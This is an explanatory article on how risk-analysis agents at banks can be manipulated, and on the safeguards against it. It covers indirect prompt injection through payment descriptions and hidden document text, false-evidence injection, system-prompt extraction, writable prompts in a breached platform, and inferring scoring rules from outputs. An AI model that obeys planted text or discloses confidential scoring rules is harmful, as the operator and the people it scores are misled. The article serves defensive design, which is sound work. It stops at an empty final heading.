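# Prompt manipulation of internal risk-analysis agents: leaked business logic, distorted risk scores and the safeguards

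## What a risk-analysis agent is and how text can steer it

A risk-analysis agent is a language model that uses data and tools to assess a person, company, payment or event and return a score or recommendation. Companies use such agents to assess loan applications, suppliers, transactions and security alerts. Much of what the agent reads comes from people outside the company, some of whom would benefit from a particular score. Text the agent reads can cause it to reveal the company's internal rules and data or to return a wrong score.

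Banks supply some of the best-documented cases. DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank by assets, uses a chain of roughly 70 to 80 agents to draft the credit memos on which it bases lending to large corporate customers, according to Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own* (July 2026). The agents combine annual reports, which can run to 120 pages, with the client's financials, outside news and the bank's own notes on the client. The banker responsible for the client still questions the draft through a chat window and asks for the evidence. By August 2026 DBS was extending the system from a pilot of 150 employees to around 1,500, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. In McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, Deutsche Bank's chief risk officer also describes agents that draft analyses for credit officers.

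Other financial systems give people fewer chances to intervene. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes chains in which a model's output triggers the next automated step, such as blocking a transaction or approving credit. A small error early in such a chain can grow into a large and lasting one.

### From request to score

Take a hypothetical bank whose agent scores small-business loan files from 0 to 100, where higher means riskier. Any file that scores above 60 goes to a person, and the rest move on without that review. The agent reads the applicant's documents, the applicant's payment history, notes by the bank's analysts and news from the web. One file goes through it roughly like this:

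1. A loan officer asks the agent to score the file. The bank's software places this request after the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user input or document. The system prompt holds some of the bank's business logic, meaning the rules, thresholds, weights and procedures by which it reaches its decisions.
2. The software searches the bank's document store and places the passages it finds (payment history, analysts' notes, parts of the lending policy) in the model's input. This is retrieval.
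3. The agent reads what the applicant sent in, such as accounts, a business plan and a cover letter, and looks for news about the firm.
4. It calls tools. A tool is a program that the model can start by writing a structured request, for example a database query or a cash-flow calculation, and the result comes back as more text.
5. It writes a score and a memo giving the reasons.

In practice the middle steps repeat, since something in a news article may prompt another database query.

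Designs differ in how they produce the risk score. In the hypothetical bank, the language model writes the score after weighing everything it has read. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype in which a separate statistical model, trained on past consumer loans, computes the probability of default. It uses 18 fixed features, such as annual income and debt-to-income ratio, and classifies the applicant as a likely defaulter at 0.23 or above. The agent workflow around it routes requests, retrieves passages from the lending policy and queries the database, and a human reviewer makes the decision. In such a design, persuasive text can influence the written explanation but can't change the probability, as long as none of the 18 values comes from a document that the applicant wrote and the language model read.

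### Why the model has no firm boundary

The language model receives everything in steps 1 to 4 as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. The bank's rules come first, then the officer's request, then passages from the archive, then the applicant's cover letter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this input as a stream that may mix several sources. The model computes the most likely next token from the whole sequence, appends that token, and repeats.

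Programmers have largely eliminated a similar weakness in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, such as a username, and poorly written code pastes them into a query that the database runs. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the username to the database separately, so that it never executes the username. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces the same pattern back to the telephone network, where a caller's whistling could pass for a control signal until a new standard moved those signals to a separate channel in the 1980s.

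A language model has no such second channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the comparison with SQL injection therefore misleads security staff into expecting a similar fix, when there may never be one. The article suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. Unlike an ordinary confused deputy, it argues, a model remains confusable however carefully it is built.

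Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each stretch of text in role tags, such as system instructions, user input, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal representation of text follows those tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model. With correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole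 conversation tagged as user input.

So the style of the text outweighed its label in the gardening conversation, and the researchers found the same pattern in other models. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate also rose with the confusion about roles that the classifier measured, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. For the hypothetical bank, a tag marking a passage as an applicant's document is therefore a hint to the model and should not count as a barrier. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that training models to rank their instructions and marking untrusted text both reduce the risk but do not remove it.

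### Planted instructions and false evidence

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which text submitted to the language model GPT-3 for translation made it do something else. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. He pointed out that developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and users' text into one string. He also showed that the same trick could make the model print those instructions, which he expected to become valuable intellectual property. He at first hoped for an equivalent of SQL's parameterised queries, but by April 2023 he had added a note saying this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

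Those early cases were direct prompt injection, in which a user types text meant to override the operator's instructions. At the hypothetical bank, an employee might ask the agent to ignore its confidentiality rule and list the weights behind the score. Although the employee needs access to the agent to do this, the UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on prompt risks warns that internal systems are vulnerable as well as public chatbots.

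Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker does not need that access. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a document, record or web page that the agent reads on someone else's behalf. For example, an applicant's business plan might contain a line asking the agent for a low risk score. The loan officer's request is innocent, and the applicant never touches the bank's software. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat service, among other systems, and argued that when an application processes text retrieved from outside, it comes close to running a stranger's program.

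*AgentVisor* (2026), a proposed defence, puts the difference compactly. Write $I_u$ for the user's request, $C_t$ for the outside content in the agent's input at step $t$, and $\oplus$ for joining two texts. Direct injection adds a malicious instruction $\delta_{\rm dir}$ to the request, and indirect injection adds one, $\delta_{\rm ind}$, to the content:

$$I_u^{\rm adv} = I_u \oplus \delta_{\rm dir} \qquad\qquad C_t^{\rm adv} = C_t \oplus \delta_{\rm ind}$$

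In that definition, the attacker aims to cause an unauthorised tool call. This is too narrow for a scoring agent, which can record a wrong score without making one.

Information injection contains no instruction at all. The attacker places false evidence where the agent will read and believe it, for instance a made-up news item reporting that the applicant has won a large contract. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, separate the two by target: prompt injection goes after the model's instructions, and information injection goes after the evidence. An agent that falls for the contract story has followed its instructions perfectly, since the bank told it to take news into account. (On the stock-trading agent that Wang and Saxena tested, false news changed decisions far more often than injected instructions did, 62% of the time against 14%.)

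This matters because many defences look for instructions. For example, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, train a filter to strip injected commands out of documents. They count an attack as successful when the model treats the injected text as an instruction to follow, so by their standard the invented contract isn't an attack.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) draws the line by authority rather than wording. It counts planted content as indirect prompt injection whenever the content is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, whether it gives a command or only makes a claim. In one test case, a buyer's dispute evidence claims a refund of $1,074.99, but the platform's order record, which the user has told the agent to rely on, authorises $899.99. Suppose likewise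 that a cover letter tells the hypothetical bank that the applicant has never missed a payment. The applicant has no authority over the payment history, and the agent can look it up. If the letter instead exaggerates the firm's order book, the applicant is the natural source on that subject, so Zhang and colleagues would call the exaggeration misinformation. Exposing it ordinarily takes independent evidence.

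Wording is the simpler test for naming an attack, and the definitions of indirect prompt injection and information injection here use it. The authority test is probably more useful for choosing a safeguard, because the designer must ask whether the bank already has a record that settles the point.

### A leak and a wrong score are separate harms

Loss of confidentiality means internal data or business logic reaches someone with no right to it. Loss of integrity means text that should have no effect on the score makes it wrong. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, gives an example of each in its AI governance framework. In the first, an attacker gets a financial advice chatbot to disclose proprietary investment algorithms. In the second, text hidden in an uploaded document biases a loan or fraud decision.

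Either harm can occur without the other. If a file at the hypothetical bank deserves a 72 and planted text lowers its score to 55, no person reviews it, but no information leaks. The agent could also score the file correctly at 72 but write a memo that quotes the weights and the cutoff of 60. If someone forwards that memo to the applicant, the bank's rules have leaked.

Computer security has treated confidentiality and integrity as two properties since the 1970s. *SPA* (2026), a security design for agents, takes its confidentiality rule from the Bell–LaPadula model (sensitive data must not flow to anyone not authorised to receive it) and its integrity rule from the Biba model (untrustworthy data must not influence actions that require trustworthy inputs). Systems that enforce such rules attach two labels to each piece of data, and *Flowsh* (2026) sets out the standard pair: public or secret,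 and trusted or untrusted. For example, the bank's payment history is secret and trusted, while a web article is public and untrusted.

Confidentiality and integrity checks can't replace each other. The confidentiality rule in *Flowsh* lets data leave only if every recipient may read it. An invented news story isn't secret, so it passes that check, and the agent uses it to score the file. An integrity check alone would let the agent email the payment history to the wrong person, provided that only trusted text had led to the email.

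Zhang and colleagues measured something close to the first gap. They tested a defence that restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, which is a sensible way to stop it from sending data where it shouldn't. Their attacks tried to corrupt a result inside the task the user had asked for, such as the amount of a refund. 15.4% of the attacks succeeded with the defence and 17.0% without it. The defence made little difference because the agent was still calling the tools it was supposed to call, and only the values were wrong. The tests covered office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes, on models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, so the percentages won't carry over to a current lending agent. The defence should fail there for the same reason, though, because the agent would also submit a wrong risk score through a call that its task requires.

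Tiwari's design has the opposite gap. A separate statistical model computes the probability of default, which protects that number well but leaves the lending policy exposed. The system retrieves the policy and presents it next to the number, so anyone who can read the output can also read the policy.

The two harms can be connected. An untrusted document can contain the instruction that causes a leak, so some designs make the release of secret data depend on integrity. *Flowsh* describes a rule under which an agent may send data to someone outside the approved readers only if no untrusted text could have influenced the sending. A leak can also make a score easier to distort, because an applicant who has learned that files scoring above 60 go to a person knows how far the score has to fall.

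## Listing who can influence the agent and through which inputs

Securing the hypothetical bank's agent starts with a list of everything that reaches the model's input. For each item, the bank writes down who can put text there, what that person would gain by abusing it, and what the agent can do with the text once it has read it. The people to consider are the applicant, an employee who wants a certain result or wants to see the rules, an outsider whose text ends up in a store that the agent searches, and an intruder who can edit the agent's configuration. For the loan agent, the list might look like this:

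| Input | Who can write to it | What that person could gain | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, business plan, cover letter | The applicant, or an accountant or broker acting for the applicant | A lower score, so that the file skips human review | Use it as evidence for one score and quote it in the memo |
| The request to score a file | The loan officer, or anyone using the officer's login | Approval of a favoured deal, or a look at the weights and the cutoff | Start searches and tool calls, and show the results |
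| Payment history: amounts and dates | The bank's payment systems | Little, unless someone moves real money | Calculate cash flow |
| Payment history: descriptions | Anyone who sends the applicant money | A lower score, or a higher one if the sender is a rival | Read the text next to the amounts |
| Analysts' notes | Bank staff, and anyone whose email an analyst pastes in | A lower score on this file and on later ones | Retrieve the note whenever the client comes up |
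| News and web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment | A better or worse picture of the applicant | Use it as evidence and follow its links |
| Lending policy in the document store | Policy staff, and anyone else with editing rights | Different rules for every applicant | Retrieve it and apply it as the bank's own policy |
| System prompt, cutoff and tool settings | Developers, administrators, and an intruder who reaches the place where the bank stores them | Control over every score and over what the agent reveals | Follow it with more authority than any other text |

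The second column should name whoever wrote the text, who often doesn't own the system that holds it. Payment records come from the bank's own systems, but strangers wrote the descriptions in them, so the payment history takes up two rows. The earlier example labelled the whole history secret and trusted, which is right for the amounts and dates but wrong for the descriptions. The agent's finished memos also need a row if the bank files them in the archive, because they repeat things the applicant wrote.

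The inputs also differ in how many scores they can distort. A cover letter can distort one, while an edit to the lending policy or the system prompt can distort all of them until someone notices.

### The applicant

The applicant has the most to gain from a wrong score, and the bank asks them for text. The best measure of how often applicants try to manipulate a model comes from hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ for text that software can extract but a human reader can't see, such as tiny text or text in the background colour. Simple rules picked out suspicious passages, and a language model then judged whether someone had hidden them on purpose. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Manual checks suggest that roughly one flag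 in seven was a false alarm, though the detector may also have missed some cases.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Applicants mostly hid lists of skills, along with work experience and requirements copied from job advertisements. Hiding such text is closer to information injection than to prompt injection, although some of the hidden skills may be real. The lack of instructions explains why general-purpose injection detectors did badly on a test set of 10,000 résumés. Two caught 7% and 5% of the manipulated résumés. A third caught 87%, but fewer than one in a hundred of its flags were correct.

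The bank can use the same basic check by rendering each uploaded document as an image, comparing the visible text with the text the software extracted, and investigating any difference. This can detect hidden text regardless of what it says, but it can't detect false claims in the visible text. In the hireEZ study, the rule-based version cost about a hundredth of a cent per file.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text improved anyone's chances. The 1% figure is also only a rough guide for lending. Some of the résumés date from 2019, when applicants were presumably gaming keyword searches. In the longer-running dataset, the rate rose from 0.6–0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. A loan applicant may have more money at stake than a job applicant but also risks a fraud charge.

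People outside hiring have tried the same thing. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection in court* (2026) describes a plaintiff who added instructions to a filing in white 3-point type, telling any AI that processed it to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically.

### Employees

The loan officer has a login, a legitimate reason to ask the agent questions and perhaps a bonus that depends on lending. An officer who wants a deal to go through can influence the agent without clever wording by leaving an unfavorable document out of the file, adding a flattering description of the client to the request, or running the file several times and keeping the best score. An employee who wants to learn the agent's rules can try to question it until it reveals them.

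There seems to be little published evidence on such employees, so this row of the table is based mostly on their incentives. But the bank knows who they are, and if the software logs every run under the officer's name, including runs whose scores nobody used, a reviewer can spot a file that was run six times before it scored 58. The bank can also have the software pull the required documents from the bank's own records, so that the officer doesn't choose what the agent reads.

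### Outsiders whose text reaches a shared store

Researchers have used the route in the payment-description row against a real bank's assistant. bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an in-app assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a controlled test in which the attacker's only action was to send the target €0.02 with instructions in the description field.

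Nothing happened until the customer asked the assistant for something routine, such as a list of recent transactions. The assistant then retrieved the new payment along with the others, followed the instructions planted in it and showed the customer a phishing message that looked like the bank asking them to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could refer to the customer's real transactions, which makes it far more believable than a phishing email.

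bunq already had guardrails against this. In the test, a crude injection set off the filter with high confidence. The text that got through used none of the familiar override phrases and looked like ordinary transaction data. A filter that inspects one description at a time has little to go on in such a case, because the harm arises only when the model combines the description with everything else it has retrieved.

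Vissers and Van hamme report no criminal use of the flaw, and they confirmed with bunq that the fixes worked. They discussed showing the assistant fewer untrusted fields, separating data clearly from instructions, restricting the links it could produce, and monitoring for unusual output. Their company sells such monitoring, so its enthusiasm for it warrants some caution. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports that text in payment references could also compromise a second bank's assistant. That bank fixed the flaw within about two days of the report.

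bunq's assistant answers questions and doesn't score anyone. But the hypothetical bank's agent reads the same field when it goes through an applicant's payment history, so anyone with two cents can add a line to the file. A later version of the case study, which Blue41 published without the bank's name, recommends keeping any field out of the model's input unless the task requires it. The cash-flow calculation needs amounts and dates. If the bank decides that it also needs the descriptions (to tell rent from loan repayments, say), the table at least records that it let strangers' text in on purpose.

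### Intruders who can edit the configuration

An intruder who can edit the system prompt doesn't need to trick the model, because the model is designed to follow that text. In early 2026, a consulting firm's internal AI platform turned out to have an ordinary database flaw that made such edits possible.

McKinsey built its AI platform, Lilli, for its more than 43,000 employees to search the firm's research, analyse documents and ask questions. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, pointed its own AI agent at Lilli without a login or inside knowledge. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which CodeWall published on 9 March, gives the attackers' account. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which software can send requests to the platform. Twenty-two required no authentication, and one of those wrote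 users' search queries to the database.

The code behind that endpoint parameterised the values that users typed but inserted field names directly into the database command, which left it open to SQL injection. The agent exploited this over fifteen rounds, learning more from each error message, until it retrieved live data. According to CodeWall, the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the AI usage cost $20.

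CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts as accessible, along with system prompts and model settings, which it counts as 95 configurations across 12 types of model. A security director quoted by The Stack described these configurations as 95 writable system prompts, and others have since repeated that figure. Because the prompts were in the same database, an intruder could have rewritten them with a single command and no software release. CodeWall says this could, among other things, have subtly altered risk assessments, which consultants would have trusted because they came from an internal tool. It does not report changing any prompt.

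McKinsey closed the unauthenticated endpoints on 2 March, the day after CodeWall reported them. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability but doesn't mention the prompts. It says an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

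It is uncertain how much CodeWall reached. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (Kiledjian, 2026), a personal assessment based on public material, finds the flaw credible but the claimed scope unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or file hashes, and its totals might be row counts read from the database's metadata. Kiledjian mainly objects that CodeWall's post doesn't clearly separate what the agent could have reached, what it opened and what it took. On that reading, both companies' accounts may be true, since CodeWall mostly describes what was reachable and McKinsey describes what investigators found someone had accessed. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* adds that the hack also serves as advertising for CodeWall, and that McKinsey's disclosure policy may not have authorised it, though Price maintains that it did.

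CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs. Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because a company that logs database changes and keeps versions of its configuration may well detect the edit. Companies already review, version and monitor changes to their code, and they should do the same for a system prompt that sets risk scores.

At the hypothetical bank, this could work as follows:

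1. Developers keep the system prompt in the same version-controlled repository as the agent's code. A second person approves each change, and an automatic test rescores a fixed set of old files to show which scores move.
2. The running agent can read the prompt but not write to it. The database account behind the search function can't reach it at all, so a flaw like Lilli's would expose search data and leave the prompt alone.
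3. The release process computes a hash of the approved prompt, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The software recomputes the hash whenever it loads the prompt and refuses to score files if the two differ.
4. The software stores the hash with every score. If someone does tamper with the prompt, the bank can find the files that the altered version scored.

The approved hash has to be stored where an intruder with database access can't write, or the intruder will replace both the hash and the content it verifies. The cutoff of 60, the tool settings and the lending policy need the same protection. The agent applies the lending policy as a rule, though it's easy to overlook because it looks like a document. These protections don't stop two authorised people from approving a bad change.

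### Attacks outside the laboratory

The bunq and Lilli cases were both the work of security companies. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of a criminal changing a company's risk score by manipulating an AI agent.

The closest example to an attack on a risk score comes from advertising. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 threat researchers, describes a scam page for "military glasses" with 24 separate injection attempts in its code, all meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the page. An ad reviewer's verdict is much like a risk score, and this attacker had an obvious financial motive. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad-checking agent.

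Most other evidence comes from searches of the public web. In April 2026 Google reported on its security blog that it had scanned Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for known injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, requests for AI agents to stay away, and harmless guidance for AI summaries. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, mostly in ways that looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the post doesn't give the starting number.

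In the same month, the security company Forcepoint published a more alarming account, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. It presents ten live pages and concludes that attackers are actively using the technique as a weapon. One page gives agents instructions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another steers them towards a donation link. Others hardly seem criminal, such as one that asks for a poem about corn. Sewani names no victim. Google's interpretation fits the published evidence better so far, but a page with a specific sum and payment link is more than a prank if an agent that can make payments reads it.

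Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, report counts that Google does not. They searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. They then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised such pages. Compliance with the planted instructions peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

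Those low numbers give a bank little reassurance. Both searches of Common Crawl used phrases typical of instructions, so neither would have found information injection. Among the résumés, where people had a direct stake in the outcome, manipulation without instructions was at least nine times as common as manipulation with them. Random web pages are also weak evidence of what an applicant would do with a document they know the bank will read.

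Criminal interest also seems to be growing. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) reports that sellers on closed criminal forums are developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them.

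The lack of a confirmed case is also weaker evidence that manipulation isn't happening than it would be for theft, because an account's owner notices when a criminal empties it. If planted text lowers a risk score from 72 to 55, the bank sees an approved loan. That loan may or may not default two years later, and a default would look like ordinary bad luck. A bank that did trace a default to a manipulated file would have little reason to announce it.

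## Protecting the scoring rules from extraction

The hypothetical bank's scoring rules can leak in two ways. Someone can get the agent to repeat them, or someone can collect enough scores to work them out. How exposed a rule is depends on where the bank keeps it:

- The system prompt contains the cutoff of 60 and some of the weights.
- Tool descriptions, the short texts that tell the model what each tool does, often contain rules too. A description that reads "use for firms whose debt exceeds four times earnings" gives away a threshold.
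- The lending policy reaches the model in pieces, whenever a search retrieves a passage.
- Code applies rules outside the model, which receives only the result.
- Scores and memos follow from the rules, so a large collection of them reveals something about the rules even if no memo quotes one.

The model can repeat anything in its input, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the retrieved policy, but not code it never receives.

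A competitor who obtains the rules can use what the bank learned from years of loan losses. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports that outsiders have extracted the system prompts of more than 30 commercial AI products and posted them in public GitHub repositories. An applicant who knows that the bank treats debt above four times earnings as a warning sign can also postpone a purchase until after the accounts close and report a true ratio of 3.9. Checks for false documents won't catch this, because nothing in the file is false.

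A leaked prompt may also make the agent easier to attack in other ways. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tried prompt injection on a chatbot running GPT-4o. The attack succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted system prompt and 77% of the time with one. The extracted prompt probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the researchers also worded the attack differently in the two conditions. Even with a failed extraction that contained almost none of the original prompt's key terms, the attack succeeded 41% of the time.

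### How often models reveal their instructions

In January 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues had an AI agent question 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts per model, and counted the system prompt as recovered from all 41 (*Just Ask*, 2026).

For most of the models, the researchers had no copy of the real prompt to compare with, so they judged whether a prompt had been "recovered" by how well the model's answers agreed with each other. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then averaged two similarities, one between answers obtained with the same approach and one between answers obtained with different approaches. An average of 0.7 or more counted as a recovery.

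A model can pass that test by giving the same vague answer every time, and many seem to have done so. Only 2% of the recovered prompts (one model, xAI's Grok) were word for word. Another 29% contained specific rules and priorities, while 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines to be helpful and harmless. Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one, so consistent answers aren't always true.

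The method did recover real prompts in several cases where the researchers could check. Its version of one prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similarity of 0.94 to the text others had extracted from the software itself. For two open-source coding assistants, the figures were 0.87 and 0.67.

Zheng and colleagues also tested defences on four models whose system prompts they had written themselves. Without a defence, the average similarity between the extracted and real prompts was 0.719. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it to 0.676 (6.0%), and a longer instruction describing known kinds of extraction attempt and how to respond to them lowered it to 0.587 (18.4%). These percentages are reductions in similarity, not the share of attacks that failed. On Claude Opus 4.5, the plain instruction slightly increased the similarity.

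Similarity does not reliably show whether a particular rule leaked, so Li and colleagues also counted how many of a prompt's key terms, such as its domain concepts and constraints, an attack recovered. In one of their tests, an extracted text had a similarity of 74 out of 100 to the original but contained none of its key terms. When they added a plain instruction against disclosure, the similarity achieved by their own attack fell only from 81 to 73, but the share of key terms it recovered fell from 49.9% to 14.6%. The 6.0% in *Just Ask* may therefore understate how much a plain instruction protects. However, Li and colleagues had not adapted their attack to the instruction, as a determined attacker would.

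An older study shows how much the result depends on the model and the definition of success. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) counted an extraction only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.9. By that standard, an added instruction cut the success of their three attacks to zero on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but 65% to 75% of extractions still succeeded on Gemma-2, a small open model. They also tested a filter that blocks any answer containing the prompt or a long enough run of its words. It worked well on the GPT models, but such a filter can't recognise a rule the model has paraphrased.

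Li and colleagues tested an existing attack on 150 system prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured, and also when the software showed the user only the final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool calls. On six agents that operate phones, browsers and PCs, older attacks mostly recovered no key terms.

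The researchers' own method still recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms, depending on the agent. One of their chatbot examples comes close to a bank's worst case. Under its system prompt, a warehouse assistant had to forecast demand, and possibly reorder, whenever stock fell below 10 units. The extracted version contained the whole procedure, including the 10-unit threshold.

Serpa and colleagues used the clearest measure of success. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt, instructed the model never to reveal it, and counted a leak only when the exact code appeared in a reply. An AI agent directed by a researcher extracted the code from 296 of 363 models. Another 50 did not leak it, and the remaining 17 couldn't take part in a text-only test. The 50 include many of the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, while older versions from the same companies,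 such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, leaked the code.

Newer models therefore seem better at keeping a secret. But Serpa and colleagues warn that their test doesn't show that the 50 would resist attacks it didn't include. A cutoff is probably also harder to protect than a random code, which the model never needs to mention. A risk-analysis agent has to apply its rules and explain the results, so it has legitimate reasons to talk about those rules.

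Some extraction attempts show up only across a series of questions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector that links each question in a session to the most similar earlier one and classifies the pattern of links. It caught 91% to 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most about 3.4% of harmless ones. When attackers could adjust their questions to its responses, at most 1% of attempts extracted the exact prompt. AdvGuard doesn't cover people who spread their questions over several accounts, or instructions that arrive in a document.

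At the hypothetical bank, a 3.4% false-alarm rate would mean about 34 false alarms for every 1,000 ordinary questions. That is tolerable if an alarm only adds a line to a log, but annoying if it blocks a loan officer's work.

### Working out the rules from the scores

Even an agent that never discusses its rules reveals something with each score. Suppose the bank's score is a weighted sum of $d$ values from the file, such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments:

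$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Each exact score gives one equation, with the weights $w_1$ to $w_d$ and the constant $b$ as the unknowns. If each file has 18 values, 19 sufficiently different files are in principle enough to solve for all 18 weights and the constant. Real scoring rules have caps, bands and interactions, so extracting them the same way would take more files.

Coarser outputs slow extraction. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits. A result of low, medium or high carries at most 1.6 bits, and a yes or no at most 1 bit. Someone who sees only the three bands therefore needs at least four times as many results to learn the same amount.

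Few people can collect that many results. An applicant usually sees one. A broker who submits hundreds of files a year sees far more, and a loan officer who can change a figure and rerun the file can get the most from each run. The bank can respond in three ways:

1. It limits the number of runs per officer, per applicant and per broker. Correcting a typing error takes one rerun, so the software can ask for a reason after the third run of the same file.
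2. It shows each person only as much detail as their work needs. The loan officer sees a band and the decision on review, while the risk team can see the exact score.
3. It gives reasons by category, such as "high debt relative to earnings", without the value at which debt becomes high.

Li and colleagues note that attacks that reconstruct a prompt from ordinary outputs tend to send many queries in bursts, which exposes them to limits of this kind. In their chatbot tests, two such attacks recovered only 0.3% and 4.8% of the key terms. But estimating a single numerical cutoff is much easier than reconstructing the text of a prompt, so these low figures shouldn't reassure a bank that returns exact scores.

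An officer who sees only a coarse rating such as "medium" can't tell a borderline file from a safe one, and may find it harder to notice that a score is wrong. This is a reason to keep the exact score available to the risk team and to log who looks at it.

### Moving the rules into code

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of common software risks, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. The bank should therefore write the prompt as though every user will read it, and keep anything that must stay secret out of the model's input.

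*AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, separates defences that only mark protected content from defences that remove it before the model sees it. This distinction is useful for checking a proposed safeguard. An instruction such as "the following weights are confidential" only marks the weights, so the model still has them and may repeat them.

For the loan agent, the bank could proceed like this:

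1. The risk team lists every threshold, weight and exception in the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the lending policy.
2. For each one, the team asks whether the model needs it to do its work. The model needs to know that it should look for late payments. It doesn't need to know that three late payments add 12 points.
3. Developers move the weights and the cutoff of 60 into a scoring service, a separate program that the agent can call but whose code and settings it can't read. The agent sends the file's reference number and its ratings of anything that takes reading, such as whether the business plan is strong, adequate or weak. The service fetches the amounts and dates itself.
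4. The service returns "review" or "no review", a band, and up to three reason categories. It records the exact score where only the risk team can read it.
5. Developers rewrite the tool descriptions and error messages. A message such as "score 61 exceeds limit 60" would undo the whole exercise.
6. The policy team splits the lending policy in two. The agent can search the general part, and the part with the numbers stays out of its document store.
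7. Someone outside the project reads everything that still reaches the model and marks whatever would help an applicant or a competitor.

After these changes, the model can't reveal the weights or the cutoff in a memo, because it never has them. Serpa and colleagues similarly recommend enforcing critical behaviour outside the model with deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input.

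Some rules have to stay in the prompt. If the model has to judge whether a business plan is strong, it needs guidance on what makes a plan strong, and the bank should assume that applicants will eventually learn that guidance. The service also needs its own protection, since an ordinary database flaw like the one in Lilli could expose its settings. Moving rules into code makes them somewhat easier to infer from outputs, because code gives the same file the same score every time, while a language model may score it 58 one day and 63 the next, which obscures the pattern. The limits on runs and the coarser outputs therefore matter more after the move.

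### What the bank must tell the person it scored

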